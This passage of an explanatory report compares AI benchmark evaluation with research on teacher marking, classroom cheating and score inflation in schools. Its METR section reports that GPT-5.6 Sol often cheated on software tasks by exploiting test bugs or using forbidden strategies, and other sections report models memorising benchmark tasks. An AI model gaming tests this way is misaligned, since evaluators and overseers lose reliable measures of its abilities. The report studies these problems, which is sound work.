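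Some attendees disputed claims that the AI entries had been officially graded. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark answers on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes, hear from the team leaders and consult one another to keep the marks consistent. The coordinator also says no formal agreement governed the AI entries. Another attendee, in *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading misrepresentations at best and argued that someone outside the companies should set and publish the conditions for such tests.

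The marks were probably about right. Both companies published their proofs, and a reader who commented on the coordinator's post checked both companies' answers to three of the problems and expected them all to get full marks. The conditions of the test are harder to check. OpenAI said its model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. But the organisers could not confirm how much computing power or human help the AI entries had used, according to Newser's *Teens Outsmart AI at Math Olympiad*. Official marking of the final proofs also does not show how many attempts a company made before choosing which to submit.

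Companies could also decide whether to reveal their results, so a company whose model did badly could say nothing. The coordinator points out that the IMO publishes a student's mark even if it is zero.

The process was more orderly for the 2026 contest in Shanghai. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and the companies had to submit their answers within a time limit, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). The Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said that the rules banned human intervention and that the organisers marked the answers. It reported that its model dots-note-3.0 had scored 42 out of 42, and Huawei reported the same score for its system Celia. Seven of the 666 human contestants achieved that score.

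Under this arrangement, OpenAI no longer chose who marked its answers, and much of the argument about timing was removed. The ban on human help is a less certain safeguard, because the public account of it comes from a company that took part, and a ban doesn't mean that anyone supervised the test. By then the contest was also becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said he had given the problems to four other models outside the official process and that all four scored 42.

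When the committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics discussed companies' participation in July 2025, one member cited the backlash at the IMO as a warning, according to the minutes (IOI, 2025). The following February, the committee planned to discuss holding a more formal AI competition than in 2025 (IOI, 2026).

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence required companies to register for its August 2026 contest by 15 July, well before they could see the tasks (IOAI, 2026). It released the tasks to them at the start of each human round and gave each model six hours on each of two days. Advance registration makes it harder for companies to hide failures if the organisers publish the list of entrants, because everyone can then see which companies did not report a score.

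### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had far more control over its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used its own software tasks, ran the test and decided how to score it. OpenAI provided access to the model, including its raw reasoning and a version called "railfree", and a guide to setting up the company's Codex harness.

METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a person. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the estimated chance of success is 50%.

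The difficulty was that the model often got round the rules. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR (2026) published the result under three ways of counting these attempts:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
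|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. This is partly because METR had few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. If a model passes most of the long tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where METR has no data to check it. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row.

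The marking rule also determined how the model compared with its rivals. At 11.3 hours, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It was behind Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both.

There are reasonable arguments for more than one way to score cheating. The standard rule counts it as failure, which suits someone who wants a model to do honest work. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly, so this rule could understate its ability, while counting cheating as success would probably overstate it. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat.

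METR ran its own test but did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI also had some power over publication, because its communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR says that both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that it was free to publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR did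 at least publish all three counts, which let readers see how much depended on its own choice. A developer can report a single score without showing this.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had a large part in making SWE-bench Verified and later published evidence against it. The original SWE-bench, made by outside researchers, tests whether models can fix real bugs from public software projects. A solution passes if it satisfies a set of automatic checks. In 2024, OpenAI thought the benchmark understated what models could do because some tasks were nearly impossible, with checks that rejected correct solutions.

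OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's makers to choose better tasks. OpenAI reports in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that 93 software developers examined 1,699 tasks, with three checking each one. If any of the three found a serious fault, OpenAI dropped the task. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the final set had 500.

The new selection also raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 16% to 33.2%. To check whether it had merely made the test easier, OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty. Scores had risen within each group, as they should if the selection had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI also published the reviewers' ratings and warned that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen some of the tasks.

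That warning proved correct. In its February 2026 account, OpenAI says it first noticed the signs in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The checks for one task required a setting that the task description did not clearly ask for, yet the model's private reasoning mentioned both the setting and the software version that had introduced it. Outsiders seldom see such reasoning, so the company was better placed to find this evidence.

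OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2 and one model each from Anthropic and Google about every task, over as many as 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct solutions, so a second check was needed to make sure it had not revealed them. In this way, the company found that all three models had memorised parts of the benchmark.

The company reviewed 138 tasks that o3 often failed, with at least six engineers examining each one. In 35.5% of these tasks, the checks were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, they were too wide, testing for things the description had not mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults. The faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark. If a model with no prior knowledge of the tasks failed all the faulty ones and solved the rest, it would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room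 to improve without such knowledge.

OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and asked other developers to do the same, which cast doubt on its own past results as well as its rivals'. A company that cared only about looking good would not have done this. OpenAI's loss was limited, though, because the best score had risen by only six points in six months and the test was becoming less useful for advertising a new model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also supports OpenAI's judgement, labelling the benchmark "Flawed".

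OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It also said it would invest in privately written tests, such as its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers mark the answers. But a developer that commissions the tasks, keeps them secret and arranges the marking does more of the examiner's work than OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks anyone could download and inspect.

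## Trials and natural experiments on outside supervision and marking in schools

In schools, as in AI, the people who prepare a candidate for a test sometimes also run or mark it. School systems have changed these arrangements often enough and for enough pupils that researchers can measure the difference it makes. In the best-studied cases, teachers did different parts of the examiner's job. Teachers in New York marked the papers, those in Italy supervised the test and copied out the pupils' answers, those in Chicago looked after the answer sheets, and those in England decided the grades themselves for two years.

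### How an examination board divides the work

An examination board sets and marks examinations for pupils it does not teach. It first publishes a syllabus, which tells teachers what the examination may cover without revealing the questions. Subject specialists write the questions in confidence, and others check them for mistakes and ambiguity. Some boards try out new questions on pupils, often by mixing them unmarked into a live test, while others do not because pupils might pass the questions on. Schools receive the papers sealed and must follow rules on storage and supervision. Markers who do not know the candidates score the answers against a common mark scheme, and senior examiners check samples of their marking.

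Because the questions change every year, so does the difficulty. Equating is the statistical work of putting marks from papers of different difficulty on one scale. One method is to include the same "anchor" questions in both papers. Suppose this year's pupils and last year's both average 12 out of 20 on the anchor questions, so the two groups are about equally able. If last year's group averaged 48 marks on the rest of its paper and this year's averages 42, the new paper is about 6 marks harder. When the spread of marks differs as well, a board can convert a mark *x* on the new paper into its equivalent *y* on the old one:

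*y* = μ(old) + [σ(old) / σ(new)] × (*x* − μ(new))

Here μ is the average mark and σ is the standard deviation. If σ was 12 last year and is 10 this year, a mark of 52 on the new paper is equivalent to 48 + 1.2 × 10 = 60 on the old one. If the groups had scored differently on the anchor questions, the board would first have to adjust for that difference. Item response theory, which CAISI used to compare DeepSeek V4 with American models, makes the same kind of adjustment question by question.

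Each year a sample of pupils in England sits the National Reference Test, a separate check on GCSEs, the examinations that most pupils take at 16. The test helps to show whether better marks come from better pupils or an easier paper. In 2026 it showed a slight long-term improvement in mathematics but none in English language, and the regulator, Ofqual, told the exam boards to take this into account, according to its *GCSE, level 1 and 2 results 2026 at a glance* (2026). The aim is to keep the standard of work needed for a grade comparable from year to year, according to Ofqual's *Qualification results in England* (2025).

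### New York's teachers and the pass mark

New York State has set school-leaving examinations, the Regents, since 1878. In the 2000s, students at public high schools had to pass the exams in five core subjects to graduate. The state wrote the papers and supplied the answers and marking instructions, but teachers at each student's own school did the marking. The main diploma required a score of 65 out of 100, and a lower diploma that the state was phasing out required 55.

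Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.63 million core papers that about 515,000 New York City students sat between 2004 and 2010. Without interference, the number of students at each score should rise and fall smoothly. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks of 55 and 65 and compared it with the real counts nearby. Fewer students scored just below the pass marks than the curve predicted, and more scored at or just above them. The researchers estimate that teachers lifted about 6% of all papers over a pass mark, including about 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. Scores on state tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, showed no such pattern.

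A rule meant to improve accuracy probably made this easier. Schools had to mark mathematics and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, but not if they scored between 65 and 69. Even honest re-marking raises the pass rate under this rule, since some papers just below the line gain marks and those just above it are not re-marked. But honest error does not explain the whole pattern, because nearly all the surplus papers in mathematics and science sat at exactly 55 or 65. Markers also had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores, so they could see how many marks a student needed. On the June 2009 English paper, one more mark on an essay could turn a 63 into a 67.

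In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* reported the odd pattern of scores. The state banned re-marking that May. In June 2012 about half of the city's high schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites. The table shows the share of papers just short of 65 that teachers raised to 65 or above.

| June examinations | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
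|---|---|---|
| 2010: own school marks and re-marks | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011: re-marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012: central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |

By June 2013 every school used central marking and the bumps had gone. This is strong evidence that outside marking removed the bumps that remained after the ban on re-marking. The city did not choose the pilot schools at random, but officials said they had not targeted particular schools, and earlier test scores were similar in the two groups. The effect of central marking without the ban is unknown, because the ban came first. The method also cannot detect inflation that does not depend on the pass mark. For example, if a school gave every student two extra marks, the curve would shift but stay smooth.

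Dee and colleagues found no evidence that teachers raised scores for selfish reasons. Teachers did so more often in 2001 and 2002, before the city and federal governments began judging schools by these results, than they did afterwards. Schools under pressure to improve raised scores at similar rates to other schools. In an experiment that paid schools for better results, teachers raised 41.3% of the papers just short of a pass in the paid schools and 44.2% in the unpaid ones. The practice seems to have been shared within groups of teachers, because a department's earlier rate of raising scores predicted its later rate when the same teachers stayed, but hardly at all when they had all left. Teachers most likely wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

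### Random visits to Italian classrooms

Schools choose their own practices, so comparing one school with another can mislead. *When the Cat Is Near, the Mice Won't Play* (Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco, 2013) uses the random assignment of outside examiners to classes. In 2010 INVALSI, Italy's national testing institute, tested nearly all the country's second- and fifth-grade primary pupils in Italian and mathematics. It sent outside examiners, mainly retired teachers and teachers from other kinds of school, to about 2,000 of some 30,000 classes. INVALSI drew schools at random within each region, giving larger schools a higher chance of selection, and then drew classes within those schools.

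The examiner watched the test and copied the pupils' answers onto the official sheets. In the other classes, a different teacher from the same school ran the test, and the class teacher helped report the answers. All the classes answered the same questions.

In schools with no outside examiner, fifth-grade classes answered an average of about 65% of mathematics questions correctly. Fifth-grade classes with an examiner scored 3.6 percentage points lower, and the difference for second-grade classes was 5.4 points. Unsupervised classes in schools that had an examiner also scored lower than classes in schools without one, by 0.8 points in fifth grade. Their teachers may have feared that the examiner would look in, or may not have wanted their classes to outscore the supervised one by too much.

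The evidence is against the explanation that outside examiners lowered scores simply by unsettling children. In a questionnaire about the test, fifth-graders with an outside examiner reported feeling calmer than those without one. Their test answers also varied more within each class, as would be expected if fewer pupils were copying or receiving the same help, and their ranking on the test agreed better with the grades their teachers had given them earlier. Scores fell most among the weakest quarter of pupils.

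Bertoni and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra marks came from whispering, copying or transcription, because the outside examiner took over both supervision and reporting. Dee and colleagues summarise other research on southern Italy that attributes inflated marks to teachers taking shortcuts when transcribing the answer sheets. The tests carried no formal rewards or penalties for schools, teachers or pupils, although many people expected them to eventually. Even so, the outside examiner's effect was large in the south, at 8.9% of the average score compared with 2.6% in the north.

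### Answer sheets in Chicago

Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a national multiple-choice test written by outsiders and marked by machine, so teachers had no discretion over the scoring. But teachers could still cheat before or after the test, because schools received the papers a week or two early and staff "cleaned" the answer sheets, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, before sending them in.

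Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, searched eight years of answers for two signs of this. One was a class whose scores jumped and then fell back the next year. They ranked each class's gain against other classes' gains on a scale from 0 to 1 and computed

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71 out of a possible 2, while a class at the 50th percentile in both years scores 0.5. The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

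Suspicious answers can arise by chance, and so can a jump in scores followed by a fall. In ordinary classes the two signs are only weakly related, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with a jump and a fall rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that cheating occurred in 4–5% of classes a year. The estimate is probably too low, because when they altered real answer sheets to test the method, it detected fewer than 60% of the classes in which they had corrected six answers for half the pupils.

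In spring 2002 the school district let them test their method by retesting over 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions where teachers could not cheat. The table gives each group's average gain over the previous year on the official test and on the retest.

| Classes | Reading, official | Reading, retest | Mathematics, official | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
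| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

Classes with good results that had raised no suspicion kept nearly all of their gains, as did a randomly chosen group. The suspected classes lost between a third and a little over three-fifths of theirs. The comparison classes make it unlikely that tired children or a harder test caused these falls.

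Stakes mattered more in Chicago than in New York. From 1996 the district put schools with low reading scores on probation and made low-scoring pupils in some grades repeat the year. Cheating then rose in low-achieving classes but did not change in high-achieving ones. Teachers who tested their own pupils were also about 50% more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes. The two cities' results are compatible because the kinds of cheating differed. Adding a few marks to an essay for a student one point short may feel like kindness, but filling in a child's answer sheet is plainly fraud, and fewer people will do it unless they have something to gain.

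### England without examinations

The pandemic gave England's teachers much more of the examiner's job. In 2020 the government cancelled the A-levels, the examinations that most university applicants take at 18, and asked schools to estimate the grade each student would have achieved. Ofqual first adjusted the estimates with a formula that relied on each school's past results, lowering about two in five. After protests, the government let students have their school's estimate if it was higher. In 2021 teachers awarded grades on the basis of students' work. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the examination boards, published these results for England, Wales and Northern Ireland together:

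| Year | Basis of the grades | Share of grades at A or A* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Examinations | 25.4% |
| 2020 | Schools' estimates, or the formula's grade if higher | 38.5% |
| 2021 | Teachers' assessment of students' work | 44.8% |
| 2022 | Examinations, with generous grading | 36.4% |
| 2023 | Examinations, with grading close to 2019's | 27.2% |

The rise from 2019 to 2021 is far too big to be a real improvement, especially since schools had closed for months. The later fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because regulators chose how generous the grading would be in 2022, and Schools Week's *A-level results 2026* (2026) notes that another adjustment in 2023 brought grades nearer to their pre-pandemic level. Nobody ran examinations and teacher assessment side by side in 2021, so the 19-point gap from 2019 combines teachers' generosity with whatever else had changed. Still, no examined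 year since 2022 has come close to the 2021 level. The 28.3% share of top grades in 2025 was a record outside the pandemic years, according to The Independent's *A-level top grades reach record high outside of Covid years*.

Small movements in normal years are easier to explain. EPI's *Level 3 results day 2026* (2026) reports that in England alone, the share of A and A* grades rose from 28.2% in 2025 to 28.3% in 2026, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Ofqual's *A level and level 3 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) attributes the latest rise mostly to slightly stronger mathematics students, whose share of top grades rose from 41.6% to 42.1%. This is consistent with the entry figures in Ofqual's *Qualification results in England* (2026), which counts 107,300 mathematics students among 835,950 results, or about 13%, so a rise of half a percentage point in mathematics adds about 0.06 points overall.

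Much of the generosity in teachers' grading in 2020 and 2021 may have been sincere. Suppose ten students each have an even chance of an A. An exam will give about five of them an A, because some will have a bad day, while a teacher who gives each student the grade they could reach on a good day will give all ten an A.

### The case for teachers' judgement

Teachers see far more of a pupil's work than an examiner does. If the marks on two comparable pieces of work by the same pupils correlate at *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* pieces is

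*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

With *r* = 0.5, three examination papers give a reliability of 0.75 and ten pieces of classwork give 0.91. A teacher can also assess a long project or a laboratory experiment, which won't fit into a three-hour paper. But the formula deals only with random error. If the same generous teacher marks all ten pieces, averaging the marks doesn't reduce the effect of that generosity.

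Among New York students just short of a pass, teachers less often raised the scores of Black and Hispanic students and of those with poor behaviour or attendance. The chance of having a score raised also varied by school, from about 24% at schools near the bottom of the range to 56% near the top.

Some students benefited from having their scores raised. Dee and colleagues compared students near the pass mark before and after the reforms, using higher-scoring students to allow for other changes over time. A raised score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate within four years. It also seems to have made students about 10 percentage points less likely to complete the courses for an advanced diploma, perhaps because they never had to go back and learn the basics. The margin of error on that second estimate just reaches zero. Research that Dee and colleagues cite found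 that cameras in Romanian examination rooms reduced both fraud and poor students' access to college. A school system might reasonably accept less accurate grades in return for fewer dropouts, though this benefit to pupils does not make the grades more accurate.

### Do outside examinations raise learning?

Supporters of central examinations say the exams also make pupils learn more, because employers value a grade more when it means the same thing at every school, and because a class cannot lower the standard by persuading its teacher to be lenient. The economist John Bishop found in the 1990s that pupils in countries and Canadian provinces with external final examinations did better in mathematics and science. Ludger Woessmann found a similar pattern in international test data after allowing for family background. But countries with central examinations differ from others in many ways, some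 of which may also raise scores.

Germany allows a better comparison, because only some of its states set final examinations centrally, and those states did so in mathematics but not in science. *The Effect of Central Exit Examinations on Student Achievement* (Jürges, Schneider and Büchel, 2005) compared the gap between pupils' mathematics and science results in the two groups of states. Better schools should raise results in both subjects, so an advantage in mathematics alone would point to the examination. The estimated effect was about a third of a school year, much less than the full difference between the groups. In a later study, Jürges and other colleagues found that pupils gained knowledge of the curriculum but were no better at applying mathematics more broadly, which is consistent with the concern that teachers narrow their lessons to the test.

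German teachers commonly mark their own pupils' papers even when the state sets the questions, so the German evidence concerns who sets an examination, whereas New York's concerns who marks it. Neither is much evidence of whether outside tests would improve AI systems, since customers and rivals already push developers to improve them.

### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

A developer has at least as much at stake in a score as a teacher does, and the New York results suggest that markers would still inflate scores without financial incentives. An engineer who has spent a year on a model may mark its ambiguous answers generously without any thought of a bonus. New York's markers also had less room to raise scores on questions that required less judgement. Chemistry in June 2001, the only entirely multiple-choice examination in the data, showed less inflation than similar subjects,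 though still some. If developers behave similarly, their marks should differ from outsiders' most on open-ended tasks and least on tests like GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI did find only small gaps.

AI testing has a close counterpart to the rule about re-marking scores of 60 to 64. When a model scores lower than its developer expected, engineers look for a bug in the harness or a mistake in the answer key, and they often find one. If they search less hard after a good result, the published scores will be too high even if every correction is right. A developer could avoid this by checking a random sample of results.

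Other parts of the school research apply less well to AI. Dee and colleagues needed more than a million exam papers to see the bumps in scores at the pass marks, and Jacob and Levitt had over 40,000 class-years of answers. A developer releases only a handful of models a year, which gives far too few scores to tell a suspicious cluster just below its threshold for extra safeguards from chance.

An AI test is much easier to repeat than a school test. An Italian class could not take the same test with and without an outside examiner, because the students would remember their first attempt, so INVALSI needed thousands of classes to get a fair comparison. A tester can run one fixed version of a model on the same questions as often as the budget allows and wipe its memory between runs. The developer and an outsider can also mark the same set of answers, which isolates the effect of the marker more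 cleanly than the school studies could. Testers can therefore measure the size of the effect in AI directly instead of estimating it from the percentages found in New York, Italy or Chicago.

The most serious difference between schools and AI developers is how much a developer can change the candidate. A teacher has about a year with children whose abilities mostly come from elsewhere, whereas a developer can retrain a model on material that resembles the test, or build many versions and enter the best. An invigilator would not notice either practice during the test. Meta tried 27 private variants on a leaderboard that already had the kind of outside supervision and marking that worked in New York and Italy, since LMArena ran it and members of the public did the marking.

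## What second tests show about teaching to a known test in schools

An invigilator can stop a teacher from helping pupils during a test, but not from spending the year before it on whatever the test usually asks. To detect this kind of preparation, researchers use an audit test, a second test of the same subject for which schools have had little reason to prepare. If pupils have become better at mathematics, their scores should rise on both tests. If they have mainly become better at one mathematics test, the other will show much less improvement. The comparison is a subtraction:

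possible inflation = gain on the test that carries stakes − gain on the audit test

Researchers usually measure both gains in standard deviations of pupils' scores so that they can compare tests with different scales. The most common audit test in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which samples of pupils take every few years. Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but if their effort is equally low each time, its effect on scores cancels out when researchers subtract one year's score from another's.

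A larger gain on the state test than on NAEP is only "possible" inflation, because the gains can differ for other reasons. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, note, for example, that weaker pupils may start to miss the state test but not NAEP, that pupils may start taking the state test more seriously, or that teachers may bring their lessons closer to the state's curriculum.

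### A district that took its old test again

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban school district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another. The district's teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores. The district reported scores as grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for third-graders in spring and 0.1 is about a month of school.

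In 1990, four years after the district last used the old test, the researchers gave it again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The table shows the score of the typical (median) school.

| Test | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Old test again, 1990 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, partly because its national norms were harder, and then recovered. By the district's own figures, pupils were back at their 1986 level, but on the old test they were about four months behind it. Once the researchers had put both tests on norms of similar date, the gap between scores on the two tests in 1990 was about six months.

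Low effort on a test that did not count is an unlikely explanation. The researchers gave another group of pupils a parallel form of the new test (same design, different questions), and the scores were within a month of the district's own. This also suggests that pupils had not simply memorised questions. The district's ethnic make-up hardly changed on average over the period. Mathematics results were seven months lower on a third test, which covered the new test's content partly through open-ended questions, even after the researchers adjusted for its difficulty using pupils in two other districts.

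The reading results are less clear. Scores on the new test never recovered, and in 1990 the typical school did about as well on the old test as on the new one. The open-ended test did show a gap, but only of three months.

Some schools had far larger gaps than the typical school. One school scored three years and three months lower on the old mathematics test than on the new one. The top school scored 8.4 on the new test, but no school scored above 5.1 on the old one. The new test's scale stretches high scores, which explains some of this difference, but the district's highest scores were still among the least trustworthy.

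*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article by a critic of this research, objects that the study did not identify its district or tests. The complaint is fair, since outsiders cannot check the result. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political consequences of taking part, and one withdrew a few weeks before testing. The researchers randomly assigned schools to the different second tests, but not to different levels of pressure to raise scores, so the study is better evidence that the gap existed than that pressure caused it.

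In this district, the parallel form, which had new questions in the familiar style, showed no score inflation, while a different test of the same subject showed six months of it. AI testers could likewise miss inflation if they only write new questions in a benchmark's existing style. The same limit applies to GSM1k, whose questions follow the format of the benchmark it was used to check.

### Kentucky and Texas

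In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and punish schools according to their results on a new state test, made up mainly of written answers and practical tasks. The legislature required the test to reflect the frameworks of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), so NAEP was an unusually fair check on the state results. Koretz reports in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015) that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test in two years but did not rise on NAEP. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron found that after three years, mathematics gains in fourth and eighth grade were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

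Kentucky's teachers had a similar view of the early gains. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that they gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit than better knowledge or skills. But some real improvement may have followed. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the state's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998. A federal report had checked whether the rise came from excluding more pupils with disabilities, and concluded that it did not.

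In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. A gain of 0.4 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the earlier scores to about the 66th, and a gain of 0.14 to about the 56th.

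The score gap between Black and white pupils narrowed sharply on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP. Klein and colleagues suspect that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more time on test preparation. They add that the state test may have been too easy for the best pupils, which would also narrow the gap.

Texas did improve on NAEP in fourth-grade mathematics, where scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain. The state test showed an even larger rise over an overlapping period. Pupils can therefore learn more mathematics while their test scores exaggerate the improvement.

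Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues that scores should be expected to rise faster on a test that follows the state's own curriculum than on a general one. This is a reasonable objection to the Texas comparison. It is weaker for Kentucky, where the law tied the state test to NAEP's content, and weaker still for the unnamed district, which had used the audit test a few years earlier.

Education Next's criticism of a smaller part of the Texas study is more convincing. Klein and colleagues gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 schools and found almost no relationship between a school's average on those tests and its average on the state test. They also found that schools with more poor pupils did not score lower on the state test, although such schools normally do. But the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Education Next points out that schools with more poor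 pupils do tend to score lower across Texas as a whole.

### Larger and more recent comparisons

Later studies cover many more states. Ho and Polikoff describe an analysis of 26 states between 2003 and 2005, in which scores rose by 0.12 standard deviations on state tests and 0.03 on NAEP. The gap was extreme in New York, where eighth-grade mathematics scores rose by more than half a standard deviation on the state test between 2005 and 2009, but by less than a tenth on NAEP.

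The most recent estimate is smaller. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared state tests with NAEP from 2009 to 2024, leaving out periods in which a state had changed its test. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. In a May 2026 draft, reardon and colleagues reported that the difference was close to zero between 2011 and 2013 and between 0.04 and 0.06 in most other two-year periods. At 0.05 every two years, the gap would reach a quarter of a standard deviation in a decade, about as much as small classes added to third-graders' reading scores in a Tennessee experiment.

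The draft acknowledges that such a gap is consistent with both score inflation and desirable teaching of the state's curriculum. State scores are still informative, because a state that improves more than others on its own test has usually improved more on NAEP too. After allowing for measurement error, Reardon and colleagues estimate that states' gains on the two tests have a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83.

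Pressure from tests can also raise scores on a test that schools have not prepared for. Ho and Polikoff cite a study in which the No Child Left Behind Act, the 2002 federal law that made states judge schools by test scores, raised primary-school mathematics scores on NAEP by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They conclude that such policies often improve average achievement, at least in mathematics and the early grades. However, the National Research Council concluded in a 2011 review that the effects on low-stakes tests were generally small.

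### Which preparation raises ability

Koretz sorts schools' responses to testing by whether they raise achievement or only raise scores. The table also gives the nearest equivalent for an AI developer, an analogy that is not part of his scheme.

| Response in schools | Likely effect | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| More teaching time | Raises ability | More training on varied material |
| Harder work by teachers | Raises ability | More care in cleaning data and fixing faults |
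| Better teaching methods | Raises ability | Better training methods |
| Reallocation towards tested content | Raises ability in that content, but can inflate the score | More training data in the subjects that benchmarks cover |
| Coaching on the test's form | Mostly raises the score | Practice on a benchmark's question format or marking rules |
| Cheating | Raises the score | Deliberate contamination |

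Reallocation includes what schools call alignment, which means matching lessons to the content of the test. It is the hardest response to judge. A test covers only a sample of a subject, and Koretz describes both the test and the subject as sets of elements with different weights. If *t* is an element's weight in the test, *w* is its weight in the subject as users of the score understand it, and Δ*p* is the change in pupils' performance on it, then

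inflation = Σ (*t* − *w*) × Δ*p*

Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics, and the test always covers the same four. Pupils initially score 60% on every topic. Their teacher then moves time from the untested topics to the tested ones, and scores rise to 75% on the tested topics but fall to 55% on the others. The test score goes up by 15 points, but the average over all ten topics goes up by only 3, to 63%. The other 12 points are inflation, even though the pupils did not cheat and do know the four tested topics better.

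An AI developer may not have to cut back on untested subjects, because it can add training data in one subject without removing data in another. This reduces the inflation but does not remove it. If the six untested topics in the example had stayed at 60%, the true average would have risen by 6 points and the score would still have risen by 15.

Coaching, by contrast, can exaggerate a pupil's grasp of a single topic. Koretz mentions a preparation book that told pupils to memorise common sets of whole numbers that fit Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who knows the list can answer many test questions about right-angled triangles without understanding the theorem. Some coaching is harmless or even useful. If a question format is so unusual that it confuses pupils who know the subject, practising it makes the score more accurate. Similarly, training a language model on the answer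 format makes its score more accurate if it can produce the right answer but does not give it in the form the marking software expects.

### Coaching for university admission tests

Coaching courses for university admission tests are easier to study, because researchers can compare candidates who took a course with similar candidates who did not. In a 2009 review of research on the SAT, an American admission test, the education researcher Derek Briggs concluded that coaching adds about 10 to 20 points in mathematics and 5 to 10 in reading, on sections scored from 200 to 800. Coaching companies had advertised total gains of more than 100 points.

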